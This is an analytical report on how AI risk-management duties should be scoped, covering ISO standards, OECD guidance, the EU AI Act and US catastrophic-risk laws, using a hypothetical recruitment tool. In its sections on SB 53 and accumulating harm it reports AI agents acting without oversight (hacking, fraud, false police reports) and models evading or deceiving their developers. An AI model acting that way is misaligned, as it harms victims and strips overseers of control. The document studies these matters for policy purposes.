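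The arguments about boards, breadth, certification and judgment are good, but they support the ISO process more than a provider-centred scope. They would hold just as well if the recruitment firm made "no false statements about applicants" one of its objectives. Only the argument about lawsuits, fines and customers gives a reason to count harm to outsiders solely by its cost to the company, and its strength depends on how closely that cost tracks the harm.

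### The impact assessments in the standards

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a reason besides lawsuits to consider harm to people outside the organisation. It requires a separate impact assessment, a structured study of how an AI system may affect those people. The company must determine the potential consequences for individuals or groups, or both, and for societies. The assessment must cover the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take into account the technical and social setting where the system will operate. It doesn't depend on the company's objectives, so it could reveal the low scores for dialect speakers even if the register had missed them.

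The company must document the result and "consider" it in its risk assessment. It may show the result to interested parties where appropriate, but the company decides who those parties are, so Irena has no right to see it.

How much "consider" requires is debatable. The standard defines an impact assessment as a process in which the organisation identifies, evaluates and *addresses* the impacts, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that filing the study away is not enough. Even so, clause 6.1.4 doesn't let the results override the company's risk criteria. Suppose the recruitment firm's assessment uncovers the 140 missed interviews among dialect speakers. The firm documents and discusses the finding, but the criterion in its risk register is still €50,000 a year. The expected loss is €30,000, so a manager signs off the risk. The firm seems to have done what the text of the two clauses requires.

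The firm could choose stricter criteria. If it adopted the four-fifths rule as a limit, for example, the gap between dialect speakers and other applicants would be unacceptable whatever a lawsuit might cost. A note in the standard also allows an organisation to use Guide 51's definition of risk, which is about harm. The AI policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements, so a certified company can't openly set criteria that break the law. Otherwise, the company sets its own limits. European Commission officials have found that ISO's AI standards do not fit the AI Act.

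In May 2025, ISO and IEC published a fuller guide to these studies, ISO/IEC 42005. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers benefits as well as harms. Under the draft, an organisation should describe the system, its data, its intended and unintended uses and the people it may affect, then assess the possible effects on them. It should also set thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. If the system, its users or the law changes, the organisation should consider repeating the assessment.

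*ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, adds that the organisation should consult vulnerable groups and decide who signs off the assessment and when it needs outside validation. By consulting them, the recruitment firm might learn that dialect speakers had begun to pay others to write their letters, which it could not learn from a log of scores.

However, ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and the organisation keeps control of the main decisions. The draft lists risk appetite as a factor that can shape the assessment process. A company may also do a quick first check and reserve the full study for systems it considers high-risk, as long as it records how it defines that term. The guide has a clause on measures to address harms, but NIST found little in it about setting priorities. NIST's table matching the guide to its own framework has a dash beside the step in which an organisation prioritises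 risks and responds to them. For that step, a company would use its ordinary risk management and its own criteria.

CMS recommends the guide to in-house lawyers and commercial managers as a practical tool for managing legal, regulatory and reputational risk. This is a provider-centred reason to study harm to other people, and it may well persuade companies that are unmoved by ethical arguments. But a company with this motive will probably stop looking for harms once its lawyers are satisfied.

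### The OECD's guidance

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, defines risk in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society. It calls this approach "outward-facing". The definition comes from the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which are recommendations from governments to companies.

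Companies should rank these impacts by severity and likelihood. In the recruitment firm's register, the 2% in the dialect entry was the chance of losing a lawsuit. Under the OECD's definition, the relevant probability is the chance that dialect speakers miss interviews because of how they write, which is already happening. The entry would probably move near the top, and a month of refunds to employers would move down unless the failure also hurt applicants.

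The guidance also covers harm that reaches people through a company's business partners. It distinguishes between companies that cause harm, those that contribute to it and those whose products or services are linked to it through a business relationship. In Irena's case, the software firm supplied the false summary, the employer relied on it, and another company provided the underlying model. They might disagree about which description fits each of them. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should stop or reduce it and help to put it right, which for Irena could mean a corrected summary and a fresh reading of her application. If the model's provider is only linked to the harm, it should use whatever influence it has over its customer, the software firm, perhaps by requiring it to test its summaries for false statements. In the profit-based register, the software firm had accepted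 the risk of a claim from Irena, at €1,000 a year.

A company wouldn't have to abandon ISO 31000 to follow this advice. The OECD's glossary treats most of the steps in the two approaches as equivalent, and it allows an assessment to include risks to the company itself. The same board and risk managers could do the work with a different list and ranking of risks. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company can keep ranking risks by its own losses unless a law forbids it.

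## Position two: protect the health, safety and rights of affected people

From 2 December 2027, Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will require the recruitment firm to reduce the risks its tool poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, even if those risks would never cost the firm anything. The duty will apply because the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. Supporters of this position think risk-management duties should generally work like this. Their model is the law on toys and medical devices, which requires manufacturers to make a product acceptably safe for the people it could hurt before selling it.

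### What Article 9 requires

A toy engineer starts with a hazard, such as a button that could come off a teddy bear, and works out how it could injure a child. Article 9 applies the same reasoning to software, but covers violations of rights as well as injuries. The provider follows the same steps as in the appointment assistant example, from listing foreseeable risks and misuse to watching for new risks once the system is on the market.

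For the recruitment tool, the list would include low scores for dialect speakers and false statements like the one about Irena. The EU Charter bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, social origin or language, so dialect speakers have a fair claim to its protection. A foreseeable misuse would be recruiters rejecting everyone the tool doesn't recommend without opening their applications.

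The order of measures is also the same. The firm must start with design, as far as technically feasible, for example by making the tool copy an applicant's employment history word for word so that the model can't garble it. Guards come next, such as a second program that compares each summary with the CV and holds back any claim it can't find there. Last, the firm must give employers information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what they are likely to know already. Telling recruiters in the manual to double-check everything wouldn't be enough if the firm could have fixed the summaries.

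The firm must also test the tool before selling it, against thresholds it has set in advance. Suppose it decides that no more than one summary in 10,000 may contain a false accusation of misconduct against an applicant. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of finding no false accusations in 30,000 summaries would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. Finding none in 30,000 would therefore give the firm roughly 95% confidence that it had met its threshold, provided the test CVs resemble real ones. Finding none in 1,000 would be very weak evidence, because a tool exactly at the threshold would produce that result about nine times out of ten.

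The firm might require the tool to recommend dialect speakers at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified applicants who write the standard language. The figure in the invented test was 75%, so the firm would have to fix the tool before selling it. The firm had accepted the same problem in the profit-based register.

Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. If employers use the tool to choose apprentices, many applicants will be 16 or 17 and have almost no work history to summarise, so the firm should test the tool on CVs like theirs. It might do the same for people whose CVs have gaps because of illness. But providers only have to consider these groups, not meet a stricter threshold for them, and "as appropriate" leaves providers wide discretion to decide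 who else is vulnerable.

### The case for this scope

Irena's case is the best argument for this approach. She never learns about the false statement, so she never sues, but a large enough test of the summaries would find the error without her help. People can sue only over injuries that somebody has noticed, whereas Article 9 requires providers to look for possible injuries before anyone suffers them.

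Outsiders can also check whether a provider has done this. An inspector can read the written threshold, find out whether the provider set it before seeing the results, and run the test again. If the duty were to protect public trust in hiring, it would be much less clear which test the inspector should run.

The victims have a recognisable complaint even when nobody can name them, as with the 140 dialect speakers who missed interviews. Rights belong to individuals, but testing for discrimination means comparing groups, so a firm with a duty to protect individual rights can also find the simplest kind of group harm. It doesn't need a theory of what society is to find either kind of harm.

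European manufacturers also have decades of experience with product-safety law, and many employ engineers to analyse hazards. Article 9 lets companies that already manage risks under another EU law, such as makers of medical devices, combine the two processes.

The comparison with medical devices is imperfect because outside bodies examine many devices before sale, whereas providers assess their own compliance for most of the Act's listed uses, including recruitment. If the firm tests its tool on tidy CVs and picks a lenient threshold, nobody may notice until a regulator asks for the documentation.

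### The dispute over ISO's standards

Engineers need more detail than Article 9 contains. In EU product law, that detail comes from harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission reviews and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to use them, but if they do, the law presumes that they comply and the authorities have to prove otherwise, as the Commission explains in its answers on AI standards. The people who write a harmonised standard therefore decide much of what the law means in practice.

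In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. European bodies normally prefer to adopt international standards, and ISO already had several on AI. But *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that international work on AI standards tends "to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI". It argues that the Act needs standards that address the risks to individuals, and that these should deal with products, because ISO's documents mostly deal with how organisations run themselves.

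The brief gives its authors' views and does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position. One of its seven authors, Tatjana Evas, had already contrasted the Act's definition of risk with ISO's in her slides, so the two documents are not independent. The generalisation still seems fair, because a company that carries out the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 still judges the results by its own criteria.

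The Joint Research Centre also noted that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of compliance. That alone excludes ISO 31000 and ISO's guide to impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and the Centre thought a European standard could include some of its clauses. But the European Commission has since said that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

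The European committee that writes the AI standards had taken a similar position by September 2024. It declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). CEN and CENELEC later consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that nobody intends it to become a harmonised standard under the Act. A company could therefore be certified to a European standard on AI management without being presumed to comply with the Act.

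CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for the new standards, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. The postponement is 16 months for recruitment software, and during that time the firm owes applicants no duty under Article 9. ISO's standards would have been ready sooner, but they would have protected the firm rather than the applicants.

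### EN 18286 and the draft on risk management

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a provider uses to make sure its systems meet the rules. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that, to speed up the late standards, they would skip the final vote on drafts their national members approved at the public enquiry and deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

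EN 18286 did not qualify because, when its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, too few members had voted in favour, and those members represented too small a share of the population. ETUC reported 1,288 comments, which the drafters had to work through before a second vote. That vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The failed enquiry may have helped, since an approved draft would have come out with its critics' comments unanswered.

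EN 18286 deals with how a company organises its work. Even if the recruitment firm followed it perfectly, it would still have to show by other means that it had met Article 9. The standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, on risk management, which is still a draft (hence the "pr").

The May 2026 version of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", which rules out the provider-centred scope. Some of its vocabulary comes from the standard for medical devices, including the term "risk management file" for the records of what the provider did. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but they choose the actual levels themselves.

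The draft's scope seems to have narrowed. In February 2026, ETUC described a standard for risks to health, safety and rights "with potential impacts on individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The scope in the May draft omits that phrase. The draft's introduction mentions damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure, but only where the damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

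The draft entered its European enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gave 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft. After publication, the Commission must review the standard before citing it. The record so far makes it unwise to count on the forecast, but if it holds, there will be about eight months for the review and for companies to adapt before the first high-risk rules apply.

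### Can a technical standard protect rights?

Critics object to managing rights like product defects. A toy maker can accept that one button in a million will come loose. If the recruitment tool handles 300,000 applications a year and falsely accuses one applicant in 10,000 of misconduct, the firm will meet its threshold and still misrepresent 30 people. Irena could say that no quota entitles a company to violate her rights. A judge deciding whether an interference with a Charter right was justified asks whether it had a basis in law and was proportionate, which an average error rate doesn't establish.

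Critics also object to who writes the standards. At a hearing in March 2026, Guido De Jongh, an adviser to the European Trade Union Confederation, said that businesses had historically developed standards for themselves and not for social or ethical needs, and that participation fees keep non-commercial groups out. His remarks appear in EESC (2026), the highlights of the hearing published by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Another complaint is that the public can't see the AI committee's agendas, minutes or membership. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has been looking into it. She called these issues significant in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect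 fundamental rights.

Ordinary readers have to pay to see the draft, which DIN sells from €173.40. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that finished harmonised standards carry an overriding public interest in disclosure, but it did not decide whether this extends to drafting documents. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

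Defenders of the standards can reply that a threshold sets what a provider must achieve before selling a product and doesn't authorise anyone to violate rights. Irena can still go to court under data protection or discrimination law if she finds out what happened. If the law demanded zero errors, firms couldn't sell any recruitment software, even software that made fewer mistakes than human recruiters.

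The Joint Research Centre also answers that standards can specify how a provider must look for risks, what it must test and what evidence it must keep, without dictating the remedy for every system. ETUC says a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, shows that a fundamental rights approach to AI is feasible. Interviews can show that companies are able to do such work, but not how many violations it would prevent.

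The reply is convincing on process. A committee of engineers can reasonably decide how many CVs a provider should test, or that it should test them in several dialects. The reply is weaker on how many false accusations are too many. The draft has an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so it adds no requirements and the recruitment firm would choose the number itself. Once the Commission cites the standard, an authority that found one in 10,000 too high would have to overcome a presumption that the firm had complied. Publishing the committee's minutes would help with the complaint about secrecy, but somebody would still have to choose the number.

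### Risks and uses that Article 9 leaves out

Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This seems fair, since a company shouldn't have to answer for things it can't change. The duty can still cover risks from a model the provider didn't build. The recruitment firm can't retrain the general-purpose model that produced the false statement about Irena, but it can check the summaries or switch to another model, so the duty still covers that risk.

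The exclusion matters more when harm builds up across companies. If most employers in a country bought the tool, some applicants would get the same low score almost everywhere. The firm could argue that its market share isn't a design flaw and that no technical manual would fix it. A regulator might answer that the firm could vary the tool between clients, but it is unclear whether that counts as a reasonable measure.

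Article 9 also places the duty on the provider of the high-risk system, even when the fault lies in the general-purpose model it is built on. The model's maker has no duty under Article 9 unless it also provides a high-risk system. If 50 firms build recruitment tools on a model that tends to invent dismissals in applicants' work histories, each firm has to find the fault and guard against it, although the model's maker might be able to fix it for all of them. The Commission's 2023 request for standards left out the obligations for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested standards for them separately by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

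Most uses of general-purpose AI are not on the high-risk list. Article 9 will require a company that sells exam-marking software to schools to consider its impact on people under 18, but it places no such duty on a company whose general chatbot keeps a lonely 15-year-old talking until three in the morning, because conversation is not a listed use. Other parts of the Act may apply, including a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight areas it already covers, such as education, employment and law enforcement.

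There is a partial safeguard when someone puts a general tool to a listed use. An employer that starts ranking applicants with an ordinary chatbot may itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all of a provider's duties. Many such employers will not realize that this has happened.

Harm to society gets the least attention. Article 1 of the Act describes fundamental rights as including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, so a determined regulator could interpret Article 9 as covering them. The risk-management draft supports a narrower reading. If software controlling a town's water supply could drain a marsh on which nobody depends, the provider would not have to assess that risk under the draft, because no person's health, safety or rights are at stake. If the software did cause serious harm to the marsh, though, the provider would have to report it,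 because serious harm to the environment is a "serious incident" under the Act.

Elections raise a similar problem. Software intended to influence how people vote is on the high-risk list, so its provider will owe the full risk-management duty. The provider could test whether the messages deceive the voters who receive them, or whether the software profiles people by religion. But in Smuha's election example, the people with the strongest complaint may be neighbours who never received a message. The provider could meet every threshold it had set for individual voters without assessing the campaign's effect on the election.

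## Position three: limit the duty to severe, large-scale harm

On a third view, companies that make general-purpose models should have to manage only the risk of catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity. The duty would not cover Irena's false summary, the low scores for dialect speakers or the messages to voters. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws like this, and members of Congress from both parties have proposed a national one.

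### The laws in California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a thousand times the one in the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The main duties bind only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

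These duties concern "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, in which this means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm on a certain scale. The harm must be either "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage and losses above $1 billion. It must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

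- It gives "expert-level assistance" to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers excluded some risks regardless of their size. A developer need not count risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share value doesn't count as a loss of property either, even if a developer loses half its own market value, so the scope is far from provider-centred.

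SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risk, and reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company sets its own thresholds, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. If the company breaks its framework or fails to report a critical safety incident, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

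New York's counterpart to SB 53 is the RAISE Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley). The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

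An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill went further. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Although the New York and California laws cover few harms, they are not strict about them. Neither law now forbids a developer that follows its own framework from releasing a dangerous model. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% or more under the EU's AI Act. Illinois's law, passed in July 2026, is somewhat stricter because it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

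Congress could still override, or pre-empt, these laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that does so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower draft that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

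In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says the bill would set one national standard for reporting on catastrophic risk and prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would also override state laws. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the state patchwork to survive November's midterm elections, although a federal standard could follow. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No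 President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For now, California's law is in force and New York's will soon take effect.

### Four test cases

Suppose an AI agent, acting without instructions, breaks into a large hospital chain's network and shuts it down for two weeks. Ambulances have to drive further and surgeons postpone operations. California's list includes cyberattacks without human oversight, so this one would qualify if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured, or if property damage exceeded $1 billion. But the duty concerns risks, so the developer has to judge beforehand whether its model could foreseeably cause that much harm. It probably could by attacking a large hospital chain.

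But the risk falls outside SB 53 if a criminal gang runs the attack, supervises it closely and uses the model to write the code, even though the same patients could die. SB 53's list includes helping people with a biological weapon, but not helping them with a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act would cover the risk because its list of weapons includes a "cyber weapon".

A model might also trick a million people into sending it $1,200 each. Theft "by false pretense" is on the list, again if no human supervises the model, and the total loss of $1.2 billion is above the threshold. It is harder to decide whether the frauds count as a single incident. If one agent ran the whole campaign over a weekend, a prosecutor could argue that they do. If a thousand fraudsters each used the model to cheat a thousand people, the victims would lose the same amount, but there would be at least a thousand incidents,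 with an average loss of at most $1.2 million, and humans would be directing them.

Biased advice can be deadly too. A popular chatbot might play down chest pain when users write in a way typical of one ethnic group, and over two years 200 of them might die at home of heart attacks that a hospital could have treated. That would be four times California's threshold, but the developer could know about the pattern and lawfully leave it out of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The deaths wouldn't have come from one incident, and bad medical advice isn't a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control.

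Finally, suppose false videos and invented news reports change the result of an election. Lying to voters is not a listed crime. Even if the model had escaped from its developer and spread the lies by itself, which is a listed cause, there would be no deaths and no damaged property. (In the EU, harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must assess.)

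The list of causes therefore excludes at least as much harm as the numerical thresholds do. If California lowered its threshold from 50 deaths to five, the law would cover smaller cyberattacks but still leave out the 200 heart attacks.

### The case for a catastrophic threshold

Supporters of this position want the law to deal with irreversible harms first and leave smaller ones for correction afterwards, because people usually make technology safer by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors. If the recruitment tool marks down dialect speakers, the firm can fix it and employers can reread the applications, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading. The Californian legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

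The thresholds fit this argument only loosely. Under them, a billion-dollar loss counts even though a company can repay it, while the deaths of ten patients don't count even though nobody can reverse them. Harm can also be corrected afterwards only if somebody notices it, and Irena never finds out about hers. Some harm can't be undone at all, since rereading applications won't bring back a dialect that parents have stopped speaking to their children.

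The FRONTIER Act also treats a developer as having done enough to reduce catastrophic risk if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would add $10 billion to the economy and has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people in a cyberattack. The expected loss is ten lives, or $130 million at $13 million a life, roughly the figure that American transport officials use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The benefits easily outweigh the risk. Someone who supports this position because some losses are irreversible may find that hard to accept.

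Another argument is that experts are scarce, since few people can test whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen more contagious. Suppose a provider employs 12 such testers and releases a model every two months, which gives it 24 months of staff time per release. That allows four months for each of six risks, but only about 12 days for each of 60. With 60, the provider could end up with superficial reports and no thorough study of the pathogen risk. The British government set similar priorities in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

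The strength of this argument depends on whether the same people would do all the work. A virologist who runs pathogen tests and a statistician who compares scores across dialects or groups of applicants could do little of each other's work, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can hire both. The shortage is harder to avoid among senior managers, who have to weigh every assessment before a release, and in government offices, whose budgets don't grow with the AI companies' revenue.

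Companies also want to know in advance whether a law applies to them. A developer can work out before training whether a model will pass 10^26 operations, and can look up its revenue for the previous year. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to these definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers could apply them early and easily, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Obernolte likewise promises developers "clear rules of the road". But this certainty is mostly about who owes the duty, and two honest teams could still disagree about whether a model that finds security holes poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of a billion dollars in damage.

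The revenue threshold also spares smaller firms. The recruitment firm would have no duties under SB 53, even though the provider of its underlying model might have many. A ten-person company can't easily pay for a safety team, and if the law required one, the largest companies would have fewer rivals. The Californian legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require another law.

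Supporters of SB 53 included the Service Employees International Union and several groups worried that AI could go rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic also endorsed the bill, though it preferred a federal law. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments can't track and respond to the risks of frontier AI unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they assess catastrophic risk. The governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, so supporters can also defend the law's light duties as the most California was likely to get.

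### Harm that accumulates

Earlier versions of both state laws left more room for harm that builds up over many events. The first row below comes from MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and the others come from the texts themselves.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No, a "scheme, or course of conduct" also counts |
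| SB 53 as passed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act, earlier print | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

California and New York both halved the number of casualties required but added a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York's amendment added this wording. The federal draft of June 2026 omitted it, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, but Obernolte and Trahan's July bill includes it. If an AI agent cheated a million people over several months, the damage would clearly have been enough to count under California's earlier text, but under the law as passed, the agent's developer can argue that each fraud was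 a separate incident.

The objection has become more pressing since AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which their models acted without human intervention. In the examples it lists, agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office,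 *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The examples in the nonprofits' complaint all fall far below 50 deaths or a billion dollars. Developers may not have to report them under SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

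Supporters can reasonably reply that small escapes are signs of a large risk, so a developer that takes its duty seriously will study them. An agent that breaks into a library today is evidence that a similar one could break into a hospital tomorrow. The FRONTIER Act would help, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt.

The reply doesn't work for harms that never lead up to a catastrophe, such as the 200 heart attacks, which are a warning only of more heart attacks. Legislators could cover a long fraud by one agent by restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct". To include the heart attacks, they would also have to drop the list of causes and add up all the damage from one fault in a model, perhaps over a year. That would reduce the legal certainty that supporters value. A developer can test whether its model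 can carry out one huge attack, but banks, hospitals and police forces hold most of the records of small losses.

### Rights and institutions

Harm can be severe, widespread and hard to undo without killing anyone or damaging property. Suppose officials used a model to search private messages and jail 10,000 people who had criticised the government. This would not meet either of SB 53's thresholds, however many people were jailed. If the officials worked for the federal government and acted lawfully, the statute would exclude the risk anyway. The distorted election would not meet either threshold, although its effects could last for years.

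Supporters can answer that politicians of every party agree that 50 deaths are a catastrophe, but would rarely agree on whether false content had distorted an election. A duty to prevent distortion could give officials influence over political speech, which the US constitution strongly protects. American lawmakers share this worry. The June draft contained rules on catastrophic risk and also ordered a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content moderation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave duties under other laws in place, and most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

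The worry about speech is a strong reason to reject a vague duty to protect democracy, but a much weaker reason to ignore rights violations that officials can count as easily as deaths. If an AI agent wrongly removed 100,000 people from the electoral register, officials could measure the harm without judging the content of anyone's speech. A legislature could add a threshold for disenfranchised voters to the thresholds of 50 deaths and a billion dollars, and the law would still cover only catastrophes.

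## Position four: cover groups and society as a whole

The widest scope would cover harms that the catastrophe laws leave out, such as the distorted election, the 200 heart attacks and the low scores for dialect speakers. A company that makes a general-purpose model would have to look for harm to individuals, groups and society, even if the harm fell well short of a catastrophe and cost the company nothing.

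The main supporters of this position are civil society groups and legal scholars. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights in technology policy, made much of the case in March 2025, when a draft of the EU's Code of Practice made it optional for providers to assess risks to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the most advanced models amplify these risks because so many products depend on them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the law should explicitly count collective harms, meaning harms that exceed the sum of what individuals suffer. This definition is close to Smuha's definition of societal harm.

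The EU's own advisers have been less specific. On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It warns that societies are becoming dependent on AI and urges the EU to stay vigilant about "individual and systemic risks" by enforcing the AI Act and other relevant laws. This advice could support either one wide duty on providers or several laws that each cover some of the risks.

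### One model in thousands of products

Suppose again that 50 firms build recruitment tools on one model, and that the model invents a dismissal in one summary out of 20,000. Each firm tests 10,000 summaries before selling its tool. About 30 firms will find nothing, and most of the others will find a single invented dismissal, which they could easily take for a fluke. If the model's provider tests 500,000 summaries, it should find about 25, which is enough to start looking for a common cause. The provider might then retrain the model and help even the firms that found nothing.

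In theory the firms could pool their tests, but they compete with one another. They can fix the model only if the provider has published its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and each firm would then have to fix its own copy.

The AI Act's wording gives this argument some support. Its definition of systemic risk covers effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". CDT also cites recital 101, which says general-purpose models have a special role because many other systems may depend on them. CDT concludes that a model's reach should matter as well as its new capabilities. On this view, the assessment should include even a bias that researchers have known about for years, because a popular model carries it into thousands of products.

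Hacker and his co-authors have a similar complaint about the Act's focus on the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. They point out that this threshold could miss a smaller model that companies have built deep into critical infrastructure, while catching a huge one that hardly anybody uses. They also see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

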